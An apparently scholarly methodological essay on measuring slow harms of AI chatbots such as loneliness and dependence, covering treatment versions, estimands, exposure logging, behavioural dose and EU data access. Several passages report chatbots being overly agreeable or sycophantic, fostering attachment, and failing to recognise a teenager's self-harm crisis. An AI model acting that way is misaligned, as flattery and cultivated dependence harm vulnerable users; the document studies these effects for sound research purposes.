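Researchers can estimate this quantity from ordinary data under three conditions. Each version must be defined well enough that a person would have only one outcome under it. Within each type, people who had different versions, or none, must be comparable in how they would have fared under any given version. Every type must also include both users and non-users, a condition called positivity.

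Researchers do not need to know who had which version, but to estimate what would happen if everyone took up chatbots, they must adjust for anything that affects both whether people use one and which version they get. For example, an employer's subscription might make staff more likely to use a chatbot and give them a paid version that is less isolating than the free one. Users in a study would then have the paid version more often than non-users would if they started. Unless the researchers adjusted for the subscription, chatbots would look safer than they would be if everyone used them. A randomised trial avoids this problem.

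A researcher may have a valid average without knowing which versions of the AI it covers. But VanderWeele points out that nobody could then carry out the imaginary trial, and that it becomes hard to judge whether the groups are comparable.

### When the mix changes

Suppose version A raises loneliness by 4 points and version B lowers it by 1. These numbers are invented, and for now we assume that each version has the same average effect on every type of person.

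| Year | Users on A | Users on B | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−1) | +2.5 |
| Next year | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) | −0.5 |

Two careful studies, one in each year, would disagree about whether chatbots make people lonelier, and both would be right. Neither version has changed, and version A is as harmful as before, but the average effect crosses zero when A's share falls to 20%. This is why VanderWeele and Hernán warn that a claim such as "treatment is on average better than control" always refers to the current way of assigning versions.

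If researchers recorded which version each person used, they can recalculate the average effect for a different mix of versions. Béal and Latouche (2020), in *Causal Inference with Multiple Versions of Treatment and Application to Personalized Medicine*, use this method to compare ways of choosing cancer drugs. They replace the share of patients who received each drug with the share who would receive it under a proposed policy. For chatbots, researchers could replace each version's share of users this year with its share next year. This requires enough people of each type on each version, and it gives no estimate for a version that nobody in the study used.

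Overall market shares may not be enough for the calculation. Suppose version A raises loneliness by 6 points in people who live alone and by 2 points in everyone else, with equal numbers in the two groups. Version B still lowers it by 1 point in both. If 90% of people living alone and 50% of the others choose A, its overall share is still 70%. The average effect is 2.9 points, instead of the 2.5 calculated from overall shares alone, and most of the harm falls on people living alone, whose loneliness rises by 5.3 points.

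### Histories of use

Few people stay on one version for a year. If a person chooses one of three products in each of four quarters, there are 81 possible sequences. Allowing for quarters without any product raises the number to 256. A study of 1,000 people spread evenly over the 81 sequences would have about 12 in each. Real users would cluster in a few popular sequences and leave others empty, so researchers could not estimate the effects of the empty ones.

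If only the number of quarters on each product mattered, the 81 sequences would reduce to 15 combinations. But order may matter too. Someone who spends six months with an affectionate companion and then six with a colder one may feel the change as a loss, while someone with the same total exposure to each in the opposite order may not. Order also matters when harms are delayed, because a harm from the last quarter may not have had time to appear.

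Researchers therefore have to simplify, and should decide how before they see the results. They might count total months with any companion app, or ask whether a person ever spent three months on version A. Each choice defines a new compound exposure whose versions are the full sequences, so the result is again an average over the histories people happened to have. People whom the first product left lonelier may also be more likely to switch, so researchers need the methods that cohort studies use for repeated exposures.

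### Four estimands and who needs them

Goetghebeur and colleagues take their main example from a trial in Belarus, in which maternity hospitals offered some mothers a programme to encourage breastfeeding. The "treatment" could be the offer, taking part in the programme, starting to breastfeed, or continuing for three months. A health authority needs to know the effect of the offer, because it can only make the offer, while a mother deciding what to do needs to know the effects of the other three. The right estimand for chatbots also depends on who is making the decision.

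| Estimand | Who needs it | What happens when the company replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one named version | A company deciding whether to withdraw it; a court hearing a user's claim | The answer stays true of the old version but may no longer apply to anyone's current use |
| Effect of the mix on offer in a period | A health service estimating how much loneliness chatbots caused that year | The answer changes as users move to the new version |
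| Effect of a trait that versions share | A designer or regulator setting rules for how chatbots behave | The answer carries over if the trait works the same way in the new model |
| Effect of having access at all | A parent, school or government considering a ban | Replacement is part of the exposure, so the answer depends on the pattern of releases |

To estimate the effect of a named version, researchers need a record of who used it, and the version must have been available for long enough. For example, no one can measure the effect of using GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT for a year, because OpenAI retired it after four months. Researchers can also compare a version with another version instead of with non-use. A company needs this comparison when it chooses between an old model and its replacement.

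A definition of the effect of a mix of versions needs to include dates and a place, as in "adults in Britain during 2026". Otherwise, readers will take the effect for a lasting fact about chatbots.

The effect of access is an average over everyone who has access, including people who never use it. If 40% of a group take up a chatbot, use raises their loneliness by an average of 2.5 points, and the rest are unaffected, access raises the group's average loneliness by 1 point. The effect also includes any distress people feel when a company withdraws a model they have become attached to. This may be the most relevant estimand for a parent deciding whether to allow a teenager an account, because the parent is agreeing to later versions as well as the current one. However, next year's releases could change the answer.

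A study could estimate the effect of a trait, such as how strongly a version seeks a relationship with the user. This estimand is attractive because it might still apply after any single model is replaced, but a trait may itself combine several features. VanderWeele describes a study of 76,362 American nurses in which the quarter with the highest social integration scores had a 21% lower rate of coronary heart disease than the quarter with the lowest. The score combined religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marriage. When the researchers examined each part, only attending religious services more than once a week had a clear link with lower risk.

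A chatbot's "warmth" might combine compliments, remembered details and attempts to prolong a conversation. If the attempts to prolong conversation are the only part that isolates people, a company could lower the warmth score by cutting compliments without reducing the harm. Researchers should therefore measure each part as well as the whole.

The choice of estimand can reverse a conclusion even in a perfect trial. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) found that different estimands for the same sample can have opposite signs.

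### Whether a trait can have an effect of its own

A company cannot lower a model's warmth without changing anything else. Retraining might also make the model less agreeable or less accurate, and a new system prompt might have other side effects. If these methods lead to different amounts of loneliness, it is unclear whether "the effect of warmth" has a single value.

Epidemiologists have argued over the same problem in obesity research. Hernán and S. L. Taubman objected to studies of whether obesity shortens life, because people can reach the same weight in different ways, with different consequences for their health. In their view, these studies violate consistency, and researchers should ask about diet or exercise instead.

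The computer scientist Judea Pearl disagrees in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), which separates the effect of a state from the effect of whatever caused it. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising but cannot directly stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, because it is more stable across societies than the effect of advertising and helps them judge any policy against smoking.

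In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (2010), Pearl also argues that consistency is a theorem rather than an assumption. It follows from the logic of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened. If the woman used the chatbot and scored 46, then "had she used the chatbot, she would have scored 46" is true by logic. Interventions can have side effects, but he wants researchers to show them in a causal diagram instead of treating them as failures of consistency.

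The two sides are closer on "AI use" than this suggests. Pearl accepts that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", has a range of outcomes unless researchers add assumptions. "Use a chatbot" is also partly specified. In the invented example, its average effect could be anywhere from −1 to +4 points, and both sides would need to know more before giving one number.

For traits, the disagreement has practical consequences. A regulator considering a rule against relationship-seeking should take Hernán's objection seriously, because the methods companies used to comply would have their own side effects. Researchers who want a finding to outlast GPT-6 have good reason to estimate the effect Pearl defends, but they would need to measure the other traits that tend to change with warmth and separate their effects.

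### Whether every update makes a new treatment

If every update counted as a new treatment, evidence about chatbots would go out of date every few weeks. Such a strict reading of the consistency assumption would also rule out most other research. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* says there is a strong case that no exposure in epidemiology strictly meets the assumption, since researchers can always find some variation. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, the assumption requires only that the variation make no meaningful difference to the effect.

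Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, offer a way to decide which changes matter. They call an AI tutor a "moving intervention" and distinguish its technology, functions and purpose. The technology, which includes the underlying model and the interface, may change quickly. Functions such as feedback and adaptive practice may last longer, and the purpose, such as helping pupils find and correct their errors, may last longer still. An update that changes only the technology need not make earlier evidence obsolete.

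Their own trial tested one configuration of a tutor called Medly. They randomly assigned 929 pupils in English schools to use it or to revise in their own way for about 30 minutes a week. After four weeks, the Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. But 31% of the pupils did not take the final test, and Medly paid for the evaluation. The trial gives no evidence about whether the benefit would persist after an update, so the distinction between technology, function and purpose remains an argument that repeated trials would have to test.

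The trial also shows how the comparison can change while the product stays the same. Some teachers reported that pupils in the control group used other digital revision platforms. If those platforms add AI tutors, comparing Medly with ordinary revision will mean comparing two AI tutors.

For slow harms, a model's function is a better guide than its purpose to whether an update counts as a new treatment. The overly agreeable GPT-4o of April 2025 kept its name and general purpose, but for a user with a growing delusion it could well have counted as a new treatment. The cut in GPT-5.2's reasoning time probably did not count as one in a study of loneliness, though it might have in a study of learning. The answer therefore depends on the outcome being studied. Researchers can group versions that share the functions they suspect of causing harm, then check whether the effects within each group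 are similar. They should still record each version separately, because a later team may find that the grouping was wrong.

### Allowing for hidden versions

Sometimes researchers cannot find out which versions people used. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to assess how much the unknown versions could change the result. It introduces the method with invented data in which golfers on a short hole who use a putter for their second shot are ten times as likely to finish in two strokes or fewer as those who use an iron. Better golfers may reach the green more often, which is ordinary confounding. But golfers also tend to putt when the ball is already on the green, and a putt from there is a different version of putting from one in the rough, so making everyone putt would not produce the same success.

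People who take up chatbots on their own may also use different versions from those they would get under a policy or in a trial. Knaeble and colleagues represent the resulting bias by K, the average amount by which the difference in outcomes between use and non-use is larger when people come to them naturally than when they are assigned. The analysis first allows for unmeasured background differences between people, which gives a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Subtracting K from both gives a range for the causal effect, from L − K to U − K.

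Suppose a study estimates that the risk of severe loneliness rises by 2 to 6 percentage points. Most of its users chose a romantic persona, but a proposed school scheme would give everyone a standard assistant. If the researchers judge that the persona added 3 points to the risk, K is 3 and the range for the scheme becomes −1 to +3, so they can no longer say the scheme would do harm. If K is 1, the range is 1 to 5 and they still can. The lower limit reaches zero when K is 2, and reporting this lets readers judge whether a bias of that size is plausible.

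Researchers cannot estimate K from the data, so they have to justify a value using what they know about the product and its users. Even a large randomised trial does not guarantee that K is zero. Randomisation accounts for background differences between participants, but without adequate control and blinding, participants may not use the chatbot in the way the researchers meant to study. Recording the model, settings and persona that each participant actually had reduces the guesswork in choosing K.

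## Recording what people were exposed to

An exposure record should show which model versions a participant used in any given month of a study, how much they used them and for what. Most of this can't be reconstructed later, because participants probably won't remember which model they had. Few of the studies in Iacono's audit gave even a precise model identifier, which is only a small part of what a long study needs to record.

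| What to record | Detail needed | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Every AI product the person uses, free or paid | Counting a heavy Replika user who rarely opens ChatGPT as a light user of AI |
| Versions and dates | The model behind each reply, with the date | Blaming a model that the person never had |
| Amount | Active minutes and messages in each week | Confusing one long evening with a nightly habit |
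| Purpose | Work, study, advice, company or role-play | Adding hours of coding to hours of confiding |
| Settings | Memory, voice and personality, with dates of any change | Treating two versions as one |
| Behaviour | A sample of replies, scored for traits such as warmth or agreement | Assuming that a model's reputation describes what this person received |

Researchers need to record both minutes of use and the number of messages, because neither measure suits every comparison. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 participants, compared text with voice by duration. Duration suits this comparison because someone typing may put several questions into one message, while someone speaking asks them one at a time. Participants who typed spent 4.35 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and those who spoke to a version with an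 engaging voice spent 6.16.

The duration of a conversation can also mislead. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 300 people and found that the average conversation lasted 16.6 hours, presumably because people left conversations open and came back to them. A study therefore needs a rule for when a session ends, such as after 30 minutes without a message.

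Voice is also associated with a different kind of use. Using software to classify exchanges, Karnam and colleagues found that people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken exchanges and 13.7% of the others. Speaking may lead people to treat ChatGPT as a companion, or people who want company may prefer to speak.

Total hours of use can hide differences in what people use AI for. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), mental health was the subject of 5.7% of conversations among people with higher depression scores and 3.1% among the rest.

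### How well people report their own use

The easiest way to measure use is to ask people. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had both people's own estimates of their digital media use and automatic logs of it. Across 66 comparisons, with a total sample of 52,007, the correlation between the two was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). Most comparisons concerned phones or social media.

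People's estimates of their use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so researchers cannot correct for the error by adjusting every estimate in the same direction. In 49 comparisons with logs, the average estimate was more than 5% too high in 23, more than 5% too low in 23, and within 5% in three. TikTok users were somewhat more accurate in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025). About 60% chose a range that matched their logged time, allowing 25% either way, and nearly all the others overestimated.

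People seem to misreport chatbot use as well. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 504 paid research participants on the platform Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11% said they had. Among 408 other participants who donated their ChatGPT histories, 68% had done so.

The two groups differ. The donors all used ChatGPT at least weekly and had each sent in about 1,750 pieces of work, so they had many chances to use it at least once. But about 63% of the workers surveyed also used ChatGPT weekly. If those workers behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole survey sample should have answered yes. A method that concealed each person's answer raised the figure only to 14%, an increase that could be due to chance. Forgetting may therefore explain more of the gap than embarrassment.

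Questionnaires on "problematic use", which ask whether use feels excessive or causes trouble, are an even poorer substitute for logs. Parry and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between such scores and logged use. The answers are still useful, but they are closer to an outcome than an exposure. A researcher who uses them to measure exposure may find a link with distress simply because the problematic-use questionnaire also picks up distress.

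### What measurement error costs

Random error in the exposure makes a real link look weaker. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. If the outcome measure has no error of its own:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the measure of exposure has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.10 appears as 0.10 × √0.5, or about 0.07. A study needs roughly 7.85 ÷ r² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% significance level. That is about 785 people for a correlation of 0.10 if exposure is measured perfectly, and about 1,570 if reliability is 0.5, because halving the reliability halves r².

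Self-reports may be much less reliable than this. If logs were a perfect record of use, a correlation of 0.38 between self-reports and logs would imply a reliability of 0.38², or 0.14. The true correlation of 0.10 would then appear as 0.038, and the study would need about 5,400 people to detect it. Paying 785 people for good records could easily cost less than surveying seven times as many. Reporting error is a bigger problem for studies of within-person effects, because one person's use usually changes less between rounds than it differs between light and heavy users, while the error in each report is just as large.

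The formula covers only random error. If lonely people overestimate their use and others do not, self-reports will show a link between use and loneliness even where there is none. A larger sample would only make the false result look more certain.

### Logs, donated histories and company records

| Source | Accuracy | Cost | Privacy | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Poor for amount, but needed for motives and feelings | Lowest | Least intrusive | Memory, and mood at the time of answering |
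| Device logs | Good for time on that device | Software to build and maintain | Moderate if they record only times, high if they record text | Misses other devices; people may behave differently when watched |
| Donated chat histories | Text and times for one product, often with the model's name | A few dollars a person, plus analysis | Very intrusive unless software removes personal details | Donors differ from other users; histories may lack deleted chats |
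| Company records | Potentially the most complete for one product | Low per user, if the company agrees | High, though outsiders need see only summaries | The company decides what to study and release |

Device logs work best when people use one machine. *Safety Nudges* (2026) used a browser extension to collect conversation text and usage. It asked volunteers whether they had a computer with Google Chrome and would keep to one chatbot, ChatGPT or Claude, for both weeks of the study. An extension like this misses conversations people have with a chatbot on their phones. Keeping people to one product also changes the exposure that researchers want to observe.

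Donated histories avoid some of these problems because they already exist when the study begins. Karnam and colleagues asked people to request their data from OpenAI and upload it, paying $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey. The files included the time of each message and the model used, and participants had been active for 714 days on average. A researcher studying slow harms could therefore start with almost two years of exposure data, recorded before participants knew that anyone would study it.

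Chat histories can contain almost anything a person has confided. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), software on the participant's own computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) went further and kept no link between the 36 students and their histories. This protected the students, but it meant nobody could later match a history to a loneliness score. The final file held the text and times but had no field for the model, so anyone who wanted to know the version would have to guess it from the date. In a cohort study, an independent body could hold the key that links names to histories, and the researchers could keep the model field.

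Studies of donated chats can be biased by who agrees to donate. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, donated their chats. Users were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or disclosed more to them, and less likely if they had higher well-being. When both use and well-being affect who donates, the link between them among donors can differ from the link among all users, even if every record is perfect. To estimate this difference, researchers should ask people who won't donate their chats to answer at least a short survey.

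A history from one product is also incomplete. In Sehgal and colleagues' research, 76.5% of the people who donated their ChatGPT histories used another AI service more than once a month.

A company can see details that people who donate their chat logs can't export, including the system prompt in force and any switch between models. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI linked each user's answers on an 11-question pop-up survey to their account. It then used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in the conversations, which protected users' privacy. Outside researchers can rarely repeat this kind of study.

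For most long studies, donated histories are probably the best main source, with a short questionnaire in each round about other products and reasons for use. Researchers should test the export before relying on it. The TikTok team recorded the screen while watching videos for about ten minutes, and the recording exactly matched the data that TikTok returned. A chatbot team could hold a few scripted conversations, trigger a switch of model and check whether the export records the switch.

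### Behavioural dose

To estimate the effect of a trait rather than a named model version, researchers need to measure how strongly each version shows that trait (its behavioural dose). For example, if they know how users' loneliness depends on a model's relationship-seeking, they can measure that trait in a new model on the day it is released and predict its effect on loneliness before anyone has used the model for a year.

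A simple way to measure a participant's cumulative exposure is to multiply the hours they spent on each version by that version's score, then add up the results. Someone who spent 100 hours with a version scoring 0.6 and 50 hours with one scoring 0.2 would have a total of 60 + 10, or 70.

People's exposure can change even when their habits stay the same. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as expressions of feeling, rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by the end of the period covered. The share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT as human-like stayed between 20% and 30%. Counting only hours or messages would not have revealed this change.

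### A trial that set the dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly controlled the dose of relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, defined relationship-seeking as a mixture of human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and attempts to build a relationship, such as the model gradually revealing more about itself.

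A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, and added it to the activations at layer 31:

New activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on 15,896 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. The dose is the multiplier λ. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

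A written instruction to be friendly can produce a similar change, but users can undo it by asking for a different style. When the researchers simulated such requests, models given written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25, although this test used doses of ±1.5, stronger than any in the main trials. In a separate study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

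For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which of five doses (from −1 to +1) each participant received, whether they discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

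People found the model most engaging at a moderate dose of 0.5 and less so at +1, and attachment also peaked at the moderate dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The table compares all the positive doses with all the negative ones.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0–100) | +11 points |
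| How engaging, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 points |
| Sadness at the end of the week's conversations (0–100) | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

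The warm models' advantage in engagement shrank because people tired of them and grew to like the formal ones. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, and faster at higher doses. Most of this rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so the end of the study may explain some of it.

The researchers also looked for people who liked the AI less over time but grew sadder at each parting, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependence. They found it in 23% of participants and estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This result is weaker than the averages because it depends on sorting people by trends over only four weeks.

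Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect, good or bad, on emotional or social health. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects over the month. But 21 sessions of five to ten minutes add up to at most three and a half hours of conversation. The trial can show how attachment starts, but not what happens to someone who spends an hour a night with a chatbot for two years.

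It also gives a reason to read settings from the account instead of asking users about them, since users can evidently mistake warmth for memory. Even among people whose model had no memory, those with relationship-seeking models rated it 13.2 points higher for remembering earlier conversations.

Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to find out what dose people receive outside the laboratory. Each model answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The researchers scored the steered Llama in the same way, so they could place the other models on its dose scale. The median model released in 2025 fell at 0.28 (interval 0.22 to 0.39). The closest of the trial's five doses was 0.5, where attachment peaked.

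### Whether one trait captures what matters

When Kirk and colleagues raised λ from −1.5 to +1.5, the model became more sycophantic as well as more relationship-seeking. Its score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but some of the attachment it found could still have come from constant agreement. To separate the effects of relationship-seeking and agreement, researchers would need a second vector for agreement and a trial that varied both.

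The topic of conversation sometimes had a larger effect than the dose. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, while relationship-seeking raised it by 2.7. After four weeks, people who discussed personal matters also had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Researchers who recorded only the dose, and not what people used the AI for, would miss both differences.

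Because the response is curved, cumulative exposure can also be misleading. A person who spends half their time at a dose of 0 and half at +1 has the same total as someone who spends all of it at 0.5, but only the second person gets the dose at which attachment peaked. Researchers should therefore record the hours at each dose, not just the total.

A comparison of three OpenAI models shows how traits can change in different directions. After OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in early 2026, many users complained that newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, self-harm and loneliness. They ran each script five times on each model and used an automated tool to score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

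| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy hardly changed, while the newer models were better at recognising a crisis and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice. The models differed more at some points within conversations than they did on average. When a 17-year-old in one script began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. A study that tracked only empathy would have treated these models as the same exposure.

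The result does not settle whether users were right about GPT-4o. All three models scored near the top of the empathy scale, which left little room for a difference. The first author's company owns the scoring tool, and nobody has yet checked its scores against independent clinicians' ratings. The researchers also ran the models through OpenAI's API with their own system prompt, so the models may have behaved differently from the versions in ChatGPT.

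A cohort study could reasonably score four or five traits, chosen because each might cause the harm under study. With many more, at least one would probably appear linked to the harm by chance.

### Keeping the scores comparable

A scale for behavioural dose is useful only if a score of 6 means the same in 2028 as in 2025. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their judge, but it will not be available forever, and a newer judge may be stricter. Keeman and Keeman cite research showing that apologetic wording could shift a model's safety judgements by up to 98%. If chatbots became more apologetic, their safety scores could change for that reason alone.

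Researchers can keep a fixed set of old replies and have every new judge score them. If a new judge scores those replies half a point higher on average than the previous judge did, a similar rise in scores for this year's models may come from the judge. The steered Llama can also serve as a fixed reference, because anyone with its weights and the steering vector can produce replies at a known dose.

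People should also rate a sample of replies each time. Karnam and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels matched human ones 77% of the time on average, and 72% of the time for whether a user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, adviser or companion. Errors this frequent weaken correlations, just as poor memory does.

The meaning of a trait may also change. A scoring guide written in 2025 for text chatbots would not cover behaviours such as laughing aloud or starting conversations. Researchers will have to add these to the guide, and should report the old score beside the new one as long as both make sense.

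### Keeping a record of retired models

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies could keep old models open to testing by letting researchers select an exact version and promising to keep it available for a reasonable time, but they knew of no company that did both. Until companies do, a research group can run the same set of test conversations on every major version on the day it is released, and save the replies with the date, settings and any visible version name. The tests cost little to run, and later teams can score the replies for traits nobody had thought of at the time. The group should run the tests in the consumer app as well as through the API, since the two can differ.

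Researchers can download open-weight models and run them themselves, which gives them an unchanging model for comparison. Michaelov and colleagues advise noting where and when the model was downloaded and keeping a copy if the licence allows, because the public version may change or disappear. Researchers should also record the hardware, the software and any compression of the weights, since these can alter the output. A trial can keep some participants on such a model as a bridging arm. But the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B is far smaller than the leading commercial models, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, and few people confide in it regularly, so it is more useful as a fixed point of comparison than as a substitute for ChatGPT.

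Unlike a test set, donated histories preserve what a retired model actually wrote to its users, with their memory and settings in place. But keeping them conflicts with privacy. Karnam and colleagues promised to delete their data within three years of finishing the project, which is sensible for participants but a short time for research on slow harms. Researchers could ask participants for separate consent to keep trait scores, dates and model names after deleting the text.

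### Legal rights to the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to the personal data a company holds about them, and participants in Karnam and colleagues' study used this right to obtain their histories. Researchers can also collect histories where European law does not apply, if the company offers an export. Participants in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* lived in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and used OpenAI's ordinary export feature.

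Researchers can also use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, to seek data from the company itself. It covers only platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants for non-public data must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, which include serious harm to mental well-being. Companies should also supply documentation such as changelogs, which could give researchers the version histories they lack.

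The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. Hajdari gives the compliance deadline as the end of November, but the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, gives January 2027, which fits the four months the law allows. In early December 2026, researchers were therefore still waiting for the duty to take effect.

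It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on search, but many conversations don't involve search. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which could be a precedent for leaving chat out. But OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is one of them. The answer matters for research on loneliness and dependence, because people who confide in ChatGPT are mostly not searching the web.

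Access will be slow even if chat is included. A national regulator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide on an application, almost as long as GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT. The regulator can extend that deadline, and once it decides, the company can ask for changes to the request. Researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot programme concluded in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) that significant barriers remained in practice. Companion apps such as Replika stay outside Article 40 unless the Commission designates them. Researchers starting a study in 2027 can apply for OpenAI's records, but they should collect donated histories from the first day.

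## Choosing outcomes and the length of follow-up

Chatbots could make millions of people slightly lonelier, or they could cause psychotic episodes in a few people in every hundred thousand. A study designed to detect one of these harms will usually miss the other, so researchers have to decide which they are looking for before they choose a measure and a sample size.

### Small shifts and rare events

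Suppose chatbots make everyone in a population of 10 million lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, and loneliness scores follow a bell curve. Few people would notice such a small change in themselves. But if a score two standard deviations above the original mean counts as severe, the share of people who are severely lonely rises from 2.28% to 2.87%. That is about 60,000 more people, an increase of roughly a quarter.

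This calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally. The average would also rise by 0.1 if 5% of people became lonelier by two standard deviations and nobody else changed. In that case, 4.66% would be beyond the cut-off, or about 240,000 more people. A study should therefore report the spread of scores as well as their average.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness, a study needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups. If it only counted severely lonely people, the same difference would appear as a rise from 2.28% to 2.87%, and the study would need about 11,000 people in each group to detect it, because a yes-or-no outcome discards most of the information in the scores. A study of small shifts therefore needs a full scale and a few thousand participants.

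Studies of rare events need far more people. If psychotic episodes doubled from 1 to 2 per 10,000 people a year, a one-year study would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the increase. A trial with 3,000 participants would probably have no cases, and any that did occur would hardly change its average scores. Researchers have to look for such harms in health records or reports covering very large numbers of users.

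### The smallest effect worth detecting

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision, so researchers can work backwards from the decision to find it. For example, a health service might act if 30,000 more people in a population of 10 million became severely lonely. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, that increase corresponds to a shift in the average of about 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of that size takes about 6,300 people per group, and detecting one half as large would take four times as many.

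Another method is to ask participants whether they feel lonelier than a year ago, then compare the score changes of those who say "a little" with the changes of those who say "no". The difference estimates the smallest change that individuals notice, which is useful to a person deciding whether to keep using a chatbot. A government needs a lower threshold, because a shift nobody notices can still add thousands of severe cases.

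Researchers often choose a sample size based on the effect that earlier studies found, which may not be the smallest effect that matters. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI changes how well doctors find growths in the bowel. They planned for the detection rate to rise from 30% to 35%, as earlier trials suggested, and calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase from experienced doctors and 688 from inexperienced ones. The standard formula gives about 1,375 per phase for 80% power, so the plan reached that power only if it combined the two groups. The main comparisons were within each group, where the chance of detecting the difference was about 50%.

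Specifying the smallest effect that matters also helps readers interpret a null result. If that effect is 0.05 standard deviations, an interval from −0.02 to 0.04 rules out a harm that matters, but an interval from −0.10 to 0.14 does not.

### Early markers and the CAST trial

Researchers can measure a surrogate marker, an earlier change that they expect to predict a late outcome, instead of waiting years for the outcome itself. For chatbots, the obvious candidates are dependence, less time with other people, and worse performance without AI.

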